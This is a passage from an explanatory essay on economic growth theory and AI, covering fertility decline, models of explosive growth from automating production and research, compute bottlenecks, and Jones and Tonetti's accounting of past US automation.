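Income alone does not easily explain when fertility began to fall in Europe. Fertility peaked in Germany only four years after it did in England and Wales, although Maddison estimates that German income per person in 1870 was less than 60% of the British level. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that births are now also falling quickly in lower-income countries and among people with little education, the groups where fertility should fall last according to theories based on income or schooling. They think the richest countries could eventually have the world's highest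 fertility, though still below replacement.

Galor and Weil's explanation fits the European dates better, because new technology and the demand for schooling could spread among countries with different incomes. Galor (2012), in *Fertility and Growth*, examines the evidence for each proposed cause of the transition. According to Roodman, Galor thinks the main cause was rising demand for skills, which led parents to invest more in fewer children.

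But their model also implies that slower technological progress should raise fertility, because it makes schooling less valuable. Huang notes that growth in output per person has slowed in virtually all industrialized countries since the early 1970s. Births have not made a lasting recovery in that time. The model can account for this if we also assume that recent technology has kept favoring educated workers.

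Other causes probably contributed. Bar and Leukhina (2005), in *A Model of Historical Evolution of Output and Population*, attribute 60% of the fall in England's fertility rate to fewer deaths among the young. When more children survive, parents need fewer births to reach the family size they want. This matters for growth models because a fall in births that only offsets a fall in deaths leaves population growth unchanged. Delventhal and coauthors also find that a country is more likely to begin its transition when more of its neighbors have begun theirs. New ideas about family life may have spread across borders, or neighboring countries may have had similar economic changes at about the same time.

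These disagreements matter less for the growth theory than the fact that output no longer increases population. They matter more for forecasting, because a decline in family size that depends on the pace of technology could reverse, while one that depends on lasting cultural change might not. Even a complete explanation of family size would not test the other half of the theory, which is how strongly the number of people affects the production of ideas.

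### A pause or a lasting slowdown

Roodman takes seriously the possibility that the steady growth of the last two centuries is a temporary departure from a much longer acceleration. In an earlier temporary slowdown, GWP growth fell, by his figures, from 0.14% a year between 1000 and 500 BCE to 0.04% in the first millennium CE, and later rose far above both rates.

The two interruptions look less alike when measured by how much the economy grew during them instead of how long they lasted. GWP grew by only about half during the first millennium, and a run of bad luck could explain that. Since 1960 it has doubled three times, and each doubling should have brought faster growth if the old relationship still held, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the recent slowdown.

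A better argument that the slowdown is temporary comes from theory. Like Roodman, Davidson points out that most endogenous growth models produce a constant growth rate only if some parameter has exactly the right value, so he doubts that the modern period of steady growth is permanent.

One possible exception is a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto. Research in the model has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate, but new firms keep entering the market and spreading research spending more thinly. This holds growth steady without any finely tuned parameter. Davidson finds some of the model's implications implausible. The number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and a law against starting new firms would send output to infinity.

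The argument about precise parameter values shows that steady growth is unlikely to last, but it gives no reason to expect acceleration rather than decline. Davidson estimates a probability of about 75% that population growth is the ultimate source of the steady growth in income per person. If so, slower population growth will eventually slow income growth. Dividing today's population growth rate of 0.8% by a beta of 3.1 gives long-run growth in ideas of about 0.26% a year, and a constant population would bring that rate to zero. Huang's model, which includes a takeoff, a demographic transition and a slowdown, also implies that growth will slow further even in the most developed countries.

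Current data fit a lasting slowdown better than a pause, though they do not yet show the slowdown's full effect. World income per person grew almost as fast in the 2010s as in the 1950s, partly because poorer countries were catching up. Rising schooling and research can also keep incomes growing for a time after population growth slows.

The coming population peak will provide a better test. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right, population will grow by less than 0.3% a year on average until 2056 and then shrink. If incomes in the richest countries are growing by 2% a year several decades after that, and the world's research workforce is no longer expanding, that would be strong evidence against the semi-endogenous explanation. For growth to accelerate again while population shrinks, researchers would have to come from a source other than population growth. Davidson proposes AI as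 that source.

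## Whether AI labor can take the place of population growth

Davidson argues that AI systems could replace people in the historical feedback loop between output and ideas, with extra output paying for more AI researchers. Because that loop accelerated growth until birth rates fell, his default expectation is that growth would accelerate again with AI in the loop.

Earlier machines did not restore the loop because they replaced only some kinds of work. A power loom could replace weavers, but it could not manage the mill or design a better loom, so people remained the scarce input in both production and research.

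Davidson also makes a version of the argument that doesn't rely on ancient data. This version is stronger because the ancient figures can establish so little. Economists built many growth models to explain the steady growth of the last century, and these models typically predict explosive growth once capital can replace labor.

### When machines do all the work

In the Cobb-Douglas formula, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), capital has diminishing returns because a fixed number of workers can use only so many machines. If machines do all the work, they take over labor's exponent too, and output becomes

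Y = A·K

Twice as many machines now produce twice as much. If people invest a fixed share i of output and nothing wears out, capital grows at the rate i·Y/K, which equals i·A. This growth is exponential if technology stays constant. If technology keeps improving, capital grows faster every year, and so does output, whose growth rate is i·A plus the growth rate of A.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) calls this a Type I explosion if A improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. Growth rates then rise without limit, but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as on a hyperbola.

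A Type II explosion follows if machines also do the research. Suppose a fixed share of them does, so that ideas grow at the rate c·K^λ·A^(φ−1). Write g_K and g_A for the growth rates of capital and ideas. Since g_K equals i·A, it rises at the rate g_A. The growth rate of ideas rises at the rate λ·g_K − (1 − φ)·g_A. The economy settles on a path where both rise in step, which requires

g_K = (β + 1/λ)·g_A

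On that path, technology's growth rate g_A is proportional to its level A, so A follows a hyperbola with a scale exponent of 1, and the time left until the explosion is 1/g_A.

For example, suppose people invest 20% of output and each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year. Capital then grows 10% a year. With a β of 3.1 and a λ of 1, ideas grow 2.4% a year on this path and output grows 12.4%. Output growth passes 30% a year after 24 years, and the explosion comes after 41 years.

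A β of 3.1 with a λ of 1 means that φ is −2.1, so ideas are already getting much harder to find. If φ were −8, the explosion would still happen, but it would take 100 years. Harder research delays the explosion but cannot prevent it, because the number of machines doing research grows exponentially even before technology improves.

### When machines do part of the work

Aghion and his coauthors also work out what happens if people remain necessary. In a simplified version of their model, machines do a share m of the tasks in production and a share n of the tasks in research, while the numbers of workers and researchers stay constant. Tasks combine in the Cobb-Douglas way, so m and n are the exponents on capital. Growth explodes if

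m + n/β > 1

The condition comes from comparing the growth rates of capital and ideas. In production, steady growth requires capital to grow 1/(1 − m) times as fast as ideas. In research, it requires ideas to grow n/β times as fast as capital. If the product of these two ratios exceeds 1, capital and ideas keep speeding up each other's growth. The chapter's proof contained a wrong step, but the economist Philip Trammell has since supplied a correct one.

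The table applies the condition with a β of 3.1. The first two rows use 30% for production because that is capital's usual exponent today.

| Share of production done by machines | Share of research done by machines | m + n/β | Does growth explode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.40 | No |
| 30% | 100% | 0.62 | No |
| 50% | 50% | 0.66 | No |
| 70% | 100% | 1.02 | Yes, barely |
| 80% | 80% | 1.06 | Yes |
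| 100% | any share above zero | above 1 | Yes |

With this β, automating production alone is almost enough, but automating research alone is not. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in their review of economic models of AI. In nearly every model, machines that can do all production, and so build more of themselves, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it by itself.

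*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the same condition for an economy in which AI can do all the work but output may rise less than in proportion to capital, for example because a fixed input such as land limits it. Since 1/β is 0.32, growth explodes as long as capital's exponent is above 0.68. Fixed inputs could therefore have a weight of nearly a third without preventing an explosion.

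All of these thresholds assume that machines can partly make up for missing workers by doing more of the tasks they already perform. If tasks are weak links, meaning that each is essential and limits total output, automating any fixed share of them below 100% doesn't lead to an explosion. Growth then depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this for AI research by assuming that each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the human-only share of tasks by a set percentage. Past automation offers only indirect evidence about the size of that percentage.

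### A loop in software alone

A much faster loop could operate without any new machines. When AI software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more copies of an AI researcher. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to

A^(λ + φ − 1)

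This loop accelerates only if λ + φ > 1, or equivalently λ/(1 − φ) > 1, which means β must be below 1. Research effort here grows only through better software, whereas in the full-automation model saving adds machines and so keeps research effort growing.

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With a β of 0.8, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years. With a β of 1.25, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, so the tenth takes almost five years. A modest difference in β can therefore determine whether growth explodes or slows down. The economy-wide β of 3.1 is far too high for a software explosion, while the 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips would easily allow one.

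Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which implies a β below 1. But it measures effort by the number of human researchers. If growth in computing power for experiments also contributed to the progress, total effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and β is higher than this comparison implies.

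A software explosion might not spread to the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors whose discoveries help one another, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if the loops together can overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop can. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to infinite output within six years.

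The 5% figure differs from the table above, in which machines have to do most of the work, because the table uses one β for all research, while the simulation includes a software sector with much lower diminishing returns. The six-year forecast therefore depends heavily on recent AI trends continuing after people have left software research, a situation nobody has yet observed.

### How fast AI workers could multiply

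A child takes about two decades to become a worker, but a company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has a computer to run it on. Growth in the number of AI workers is therefore limited by how fast the economy can produce chips, data centers and electricity.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for this alone to produce explosive growth, with no improvement in technology. They give labor an exponent of 0.7 and let investment buy both ordinary capital and AI workers. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

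$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. For an actual cost, they start from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second. At the hardware prices of the time, a computer that fast cost about $15,000. The formula gives almost exactly this threshold when people save 20% of output, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries.

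Growth in this model is proportional to the cost of an AI worker raised to the power −0.7, so doubling the cost to $30,000 lowers growth from 30% to about 18%. At $150,000 per worker, growth would be 6%. The calculation treats depreciation as negligible. If a fifth of the AI hardware and a twentieth of other capital wore out each year, growth at the original cost would be about 15%, which is still several times today's rate but does not meet the usual definition of explosive growth.

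Erdil and Besiroglu find that a delay of a few years between paying for AI workers and putting them to work would reduce growth only slightly. Physical limits are harder to assess. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that limits on land, energy and other inputs could slow growth, but object that people who raise this point seldom calculate how much growth those limits would still allow.

Aghion and his coauthors illustrate why energy might be a tighter limit than computing. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, whereas power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits further gains. In the full-automation model, A improves all machines equally. But if chips improve quickly and electricity supply does not, growth in the number of AI workers eventually depends on how fast people can build power plants.

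Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. By their account, Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% probability if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. The gap between the two estimates is larger than the difference between these figures, because Erdil and Besiroglu's already allows for the possibility that such AI never arrives. They also caution that any such estimate relies on economic models applied far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

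### Whether research labor can replace experiments

In Kremer's theory, each additional person adds to the supply of ideas without needing any equipment. But AI researchers would need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them. If computing power is scarce, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this problem is by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research staff and the computing power used for research. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. They inferred it from how companies changed their mix of the two when relative prices changed.

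If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for scarce computing power, for example by improving the choice of experiments, and the condition for a software explosion is the same as before. If σ is below 1, computing power limits research no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause one.

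Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations in total. They obtained two contradictory results:

- Measuring the input as computing power gave a σ of 2.58, so staff and computing power can easily replace each other. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending toward it.
- Measuring the input as experiments close to the size of the largest models gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra staff are useless without extra experiments. Models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them.

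The second version seems closer to how AI research works if small experiments are a poor guide to large models, but its data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Training computing therefore appears on both sides of their regression, and the estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with wages and computing prices. They warn that this version could be badly wrong. The study shows how much depends on σ but does not establish whether σ is above or below 1.

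### AI's present contribution to AI research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer a way to check whether the software loop is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating if human staff and computing power stopped growing. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

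They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software by themselves. The loop would therefore need to be about two-thirds stronger to sustain itself. They also find ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The 9% is a rough estimate based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. Research may speed up less than engineering if people still choose the experiments or wait for computing power. But an average since the launch of coding agents will understate the current figure if it is rising. Cunningham and colleagues list the share of technical advances produced by AI as one of the most important unknowns, and ask AI companies to publish it.

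Forecasts of full automation vary. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic who relied on public information, puts the chance at 60% or more that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, who broadly agreed that AI would progress from assistant to autonomous developer but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use, which would make the feedback loop harder for outsiders to measure just as it became stronger.

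### Benjamin Jones's objections

The most detailed critique of Davidson's case comes from the economist Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's coauthors. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Jones considers growth of 30% a year very unlikely.

Jones first objects to the argument that because growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it might do so again. The ratio depends on a poorly known ancient rate. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. It is more reliable to say that growth has risen by about 3 percentage points, which is no precedent for the 27-point rise needed to reach 30%.

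Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%. He also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of the world economy, which would exclude arbitrarily low rates. But he accepted that the exact ratio is unreliable. Comparing ratios makes sense only if growth depends on a power of the economy's size, and that relationship is in dispute.

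Jones's second objection is that 25 years of 30% growth would make people roughly a thousand times richer, whereas average American income today is only about a hundred times the level needed to survive. Davidson answered that AI could raise output greatly without new kinds of infrastructure. If everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, world income per person would rise a hundredfold, which takes 18 years at 30% growth. AI could also provide expert medical, legal and business advice in unlimited quantities, and guide less skilled workers through practical jobs.

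Jones was not persuaded that AI would bring poor countries up to the level of rich ones, because corruption, conflict and weak property rights hold many poor countries back. Another problem with Davidson's example is that part of what rich people buy is scarce land and other people's time, and no technology can give everyone a hundred times more of those.

### Bottlenecks and physical work

Jones mainly objects that output depends on whatever remains hard to improve. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Because such machines made food cheap, farming shrank from about half of the economy to a few percent, and further improvements in farming now add little to total output. Other automated work could likewise shrink as a share of the economy. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get passengers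 across town any faster. Faster travel requires new inventions, which often require slow physical experiments. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for someone to build one.

The two economists disagreed about how tight the bottleneck is. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks while output from the other half stayed the same. Jones calculated that income would rise by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that it would quadruple. In the standard formula for combining tasks, output rises by a factor of

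2^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson's answer corresponds to a σ of two-thirds and Jones's to about 0.37. Neither figure allows for people moving from the automated tasks to the others. If half of all workers did so and were just as productive there, output would rise threefold on Jones's assumption and eightfold on Davidson's.

An eightfold rise is still limited, and growth of 30% a year would reach it in only eight years. Sustained explosive growth requires AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks, including physical ones. Davidson suggested that AI could direct robots in factories and on building sites, or invent things people would value highly, such as treatments that greatly extend life. If robots can do nearly all physical work, including building robots, the economy approaches the full-automation case. Otherwise, rapid progress in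 software would produce a large one-time gain.

By the end of the exchange, Jones's and Davidson's views had moved closer. Jones found 30% annual growth more plausible if it lasted only a decade or so, and Davidson agreed that it becomes less plausible the longer it lasts. Ten years at that rate would multiply output by about 14, which would still be the fastest economic change in history.

Jones also wrote in the review that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive work. That point is much weaker now that AI systems contribute to AI research. The arguments about physical work and experiments have held up better, because progress in software does not directly refute them.

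### Who decides to reinvest

The number of AI workers will grow only if companies, governments and investors choose to buy more of them, and those choices could change as economic growth speeds up. Population growth before the demographic transition did not depend on anyone planning to expand the economy.

Erdil and Besiroglu note that AI could raise saving by concentrating income among people who save much of it, or lower saving because people who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save now. In the model they used to find the cost threshold, growth is proportional to the saving rate.

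Very fast innovation could also discourage the investment it needs. Aghion and his coauthors describe a case in which machines do the first step of each invention and people do the second. If new products replace old ones almost immediately, nobody has time to profit from the second step, so human research falls and growth slows. This objection applies only while people remain essential to research.

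Politics is a more immediate constraint. Jones expects doctors, lawyers and public employees whose jobs are at risk to resist automation, as displaced workers have in the past. Davidson thinks this resistance could delay automation for a long time but not permanently, because a single region that allowed full automation would soon outgrow the others or persuade them to follow. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that preventing explosive growth through regulation would generally require lasting global cooperation. This argument is reasonable for the long run, but it assumes that a region growing explosively could still buy the chips, energy and minerals it needed from regions that objected.

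### A different loop has a different exponent

Even if AI does restore the feedback between output and ideas, the scale exponent from the historical record need not apply to it. The full-automation model gives its own formula. If a fixed resource such as land has a weight of a, so that output is A·K^(1−a), the same steps as before lead to

B = (1 − a·β) / (1 − a·β + β + 1/λ)

When λ is 1, Kremer's formula for the population loop's exponent is B = 1 − a·β. This exponent and the AI loop's exponent are both positive exactly when a·β is below 1, so any values that let the population loop accelerate also let the AI loop accelerate. But the two exponents have very different values. The table sets a to 0.1 and λ to 1.

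| β | B with people | B with machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 3.1 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 4.0 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

With a β of 3.1, each doubling of the economy raises the growth rate by 61% in the population loop but by only 10% in the machine loop. This is because Kremer's model lets population adjust at once to the food supply. When land's weight is one tenth, a 1% improvement in technology soon supports about 10% more people. Machines accumulate more gradually because people have to pay for them out of each year's output.

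Growth could still be fast with a lower exponent, because the machine economy could start from a much higher growth rate. The exponent would also be higher if research made AI workers cheaper faster than it improved other machines, as the software loop suggests it might. Estimating the exponent would require evidence on how quickly the cost of AI workers falls, how hard automated research becomes, and how much energy and other scarce inputs matter. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 comes from an economy in which people did the research, so it provides no evidence on the cost of AI workers and little on the other two questions.

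Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of exponent. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, an exponent of 0.55 would put the explosion six years away, and an exponent of 0.14 about 24 years away.

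## Growth accounting of past automation

If every task is essential, growth depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks people still do. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford estimated that pace for the United States since 1950, calculated how much productivity growth depended on it, and ran a similar model into the future. They describe the work as preliminary. The figures below come from the March 2026 version except where noted.

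### Tasks that either machines or people can do

Output in the model combines a fixed set of tasks:

Y = Z·(Σ αᵢ·Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is its weight, and Z covers other sources of productivity, such as better-quality products. Machines or workers can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The methods change, but the tasks stay the same. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

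Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3, which makes tasks weak links. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Computers' share of US business income gives some support for a low σ. It fell from about 4.3% in the dot-com era to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

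### Separating better machines from better workers

The accounting splits growth in total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' advantage

The baseline is how fast workers improve at their tasks, plus growth in Z. The machines' advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than workers do at theirs.

A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself leaves the firm's costs unchanged and adds nothing to growth. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. Automation's contribution to growth can therefore be zero or very large, depending on whether one counts those later improvements.

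To estimate the baseline, Jones and Tonetti start from the 2.3% annual growth in labor-augmenting productivity, which is output per unit of labor adjusted for changes in labor's share of income. Part of that growth came from automation, which concentrates the same workers on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this effect adds at least x/(1 − σ) to annual growth, and the rest is the baseline.

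The "at least" depends on the key assumption that the tasks next in line for automation use at least as much labor, on average, as the other tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. People evolved to walk and see, but not to play chess or do difficult mathematics. If the assumption is wrong, the baseline could be higher and the machines' advantage smaller. Jones and Tonetti say future research could test the assumption.

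### Asking a language model about 1950

No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool. For each industry, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how far firms had automated each one at intervals of about a decade. The automated share is the average across tasks. For private business as a whole, it was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

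The share of tasks left to people therefore fell from 67% to 19% in 73 years, or 1.7% a year. The pace hardly changed: it was 1.6% a year until 1975, 1.9% from 1975 to 2000, and 1.7% since.

Jones and Tonetti call this a heroic measurement, and it is the weakest part of the study. Every task counts equally, so a list that divides management into ten tasks and painting into one will show less automation than a list that does the reverse. Jones and Tonetti have not yet repeated the exercise to see how much the answers vary. The published instructions for motor vehicles also refer to the fraction of farms that have automated each task, a phrase apparently copied from the agriculture version.

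### How much growth depended on automation

With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks adds 2.4% a year, so the baseline is at most −0.1%. TFP grew 1.2% a year and capital's share of income averaged 35%, so the machines' advantage is at least 3.6 points a year.

A baseline near zero means that workers barely improved at their tasks, unless something else held productivity back. This is plausible because the TFP figures already exclude the effect of more schooling. Without a computer, a graduate today is probably little better at inverting matrices or writing essays than a graduate in 1950 was.

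Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms had kept the 1950 division of tasks between machines and workers while both improved at their actual rates. The table gives the results for all private business and for five industries. For the industries, they hold that division fixed starting in 1950 or 1987. The last two columns are lower bounds.

| Sector | Freeze begins | TFP growth, % a year | Human tasks automated, % a year | Machines' advantage, points a year | TFP growth lost |
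|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 50% |

In the frozen economy, machines become extremely good at a third of tasks while the other two-thirds hold output back. Capital's share of income falls to almost zero, whereas it actually rose to 42%. Better machines then add almost nothing to growth, because their contribution is their advantage multiplied by capital's share. Most industries lose less than private business as a whole, mainly because their freeze starts 37 years later.

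The calculation behind the 87% ignores the other work engineers would have done if they could not apply machines to new tasks, so the figure is not an estimate of the loss from a ban on new automation.

The results for private business depend heavily on σ and even more on the language model's estimates:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, % a year (at most) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
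| Machines' advantage, points a year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. Halving the automation rate nearly eliminates the result. An advantage of 0.1 points multiplied by a capital share of 35% gives less than 0.04 points of growth a year, about 3% of the total. At half the measured rate, machines would have done 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%, and an error that large is plausible when a language model judges how tasks were done across seven decades. These are lower bounds, so the true contribution could still be large, but the data would no longer show it.

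The estimates have also changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti put the machines' advantage at 5 points or more in January 2026, and at 3 or more across all sectors in March. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, reports that automation accounted for around half of past growth. A more recent version uses a σ of 0.2, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post that criticizes their forecasts. If the other March figures stayed the same, that would lower the advantage in private business to about 3 points.

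### The weak-link formula

The same production function limits how much AI can add by mastering some tasks and leaving the rest as they are. Suppose that tasks worth a share s of output become infinitely productive. Each group of tasks contributes to Y^((σ−1)/σ) in proportion to its share of income. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and infinity raised to a negative power is zero. The automated group's contribution therefore vanishes, leaving 1 − s of the original total. Solving for output gives

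new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s set to one half, this formula underlies Davidson's disagreement with Benjamin Jones over bottlenecks. The table shows how many times larger output becomes in three other cases.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (one third of output) | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
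| Everything except 5% of output | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

When the share is small and σ is 0.5, the percentage gain is about equal to the share. The 2% for software covers only the publishing industries that produce it, so it leaves out programmers at banks, retailers and other firms. The figure for cognitive work assumes that such work accounts for half of all wages, which are about two-thirds of output.

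As in Davidson's exchange with Benjamin Jones, the gains would be larger if workers moved to the tasks that AI had not automated. If everyone who did cognitive work moved and was just as productive there, labor in the remaining human tasks would double, and with a σ of 0.3 output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. Many office workers would make poor electricians or nurses at first, so the actual gain would probably be between these two figures. The formula also leaves out anything AI might invent to improve the remaining tasks, because accounting for that requires a model that includes research.

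### Two forecasts

In Jones and Tonetti's model of the future, a fixed share of output pays for research, and research adds to a single stock of ideas. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve workers. As machines improve, firms use them for more tasks, output rises, and more money goes to research. The research parameters come from Bloom and colleagues and imply a beta of 3, which means ideas get harder to find at about the rate measured for the United States.

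The first forecast treats AI as a continuation of past automation, with machines improving as they have in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%.

The second assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage was 9.5 percentage points a year. Under this assumption, growth is 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

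This second forecast starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it is already wrong about the present. It is more useful as an estimate of how long an explosion would take once machines everywhere began improving at the computer industry's pace. If that began in 2030, the same path would lead to infinite income around 2070.

Revisions have lowered the forecast for the continuation scenario and raised the one for the computer scenario. In Charles Jones's February 2026 slides, growth in the continuation scenario rises from 1.8% to 4.3% over about sixty years. In his May slides, it rises from 2.0% to only 3.0% over a similar period. The May slides also include a faster version of the computer scenario, in which growth reaches 13% in 2040.

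### When growth explodes

Whether growth in the model eventually explodes depends on an index of increasing returns:

index = (1/β) × [θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s)]

Here θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which a 1% increase in ideas raises the productivity of workers and machines, and s is now capital's long-run share of income. Dividing by 1 − s accounts for the extra machines that extra output pays for. Jones and Tonetti use a θ_L of 0.5 and an s of 0.36. The index is 0.95 with the θ_K for private business (4.13) and 2.06 with the θ_K for computers (9.96).

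Above 1, each round of ideas, output and research is stronger than the one before, and growth explodes even if the population is constant. Below 1, growth in income per person settles at

index × population growth / (1 − index)

With an index of 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, the long-run growth rate is 19% a year. Even the continuation scenario therefore heads toward very fast growth, but so slowly that little of it appears this century. The long-run rate also depends on population growth, falling to 9.5% if population growth halves and to zero if the population stays constant.

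Because the index is so close to 1, small changes in its inputs can switch the prediction between steady and explosive growth. If the other values stay the same, raising capital's long-run share of income from 36% to 38% pushes the index above 1. The actual share in 2023 was 42%. The index also depends on the language model's estimates. In Jones and Tonetti's rough version of the index, which depends mainly on the automation rate, halving that rate lowers the index for private business to about 0.6. Growth would then settle at less than 1.5% a year.

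For the computer scenario, the index minus 1 is close to the scale exponent, B. With B = 1.06 and initial growth of 4.2%, the explosion would come in 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 22, years. It takes nearly 40 years in the full simulation because tasks that still need people hold output back until machines take them over.

### Three futures that look alike for 75 years

Jones and Tonetti run each forecast with three assumptions about the last human tasks:

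- Machines eventually do every task. Growth explodes, and all income goes to the owners of capital.
- People always do 3% of tasks. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks, and nearly all income goes to workers.
- The human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Capital's share of income settles at about 36%, and the index determines what happens to growth.

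In the continuation scenario, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. They differ only in what happens to the last few percent of tasks, and people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If that share fell 1.7% a year, it would take more than a century to reach 3%. Automation speeds up in the model, so the share reaches 3% sooner, but for decades the same tasks limit output in all three cases.

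If automation continues at roughly its past pace, growth statistics from the next few decades will not show whether an explosion is coming. Historical data cannot show this either, because no economy has come close to automating its last 3% of tasks.

### Other estimates of substitution

When wages rise, firms can move whole tasks from workers to machines, and they can also do more of some tasks and less of others. The measured elasticity between capital and labor includes both responses, so it should be higher than σ, the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 partly for this reason. They also cite Gechert and colleagues' survey of published estimates, which puts the capital-labor elasticity itself at 0.3.

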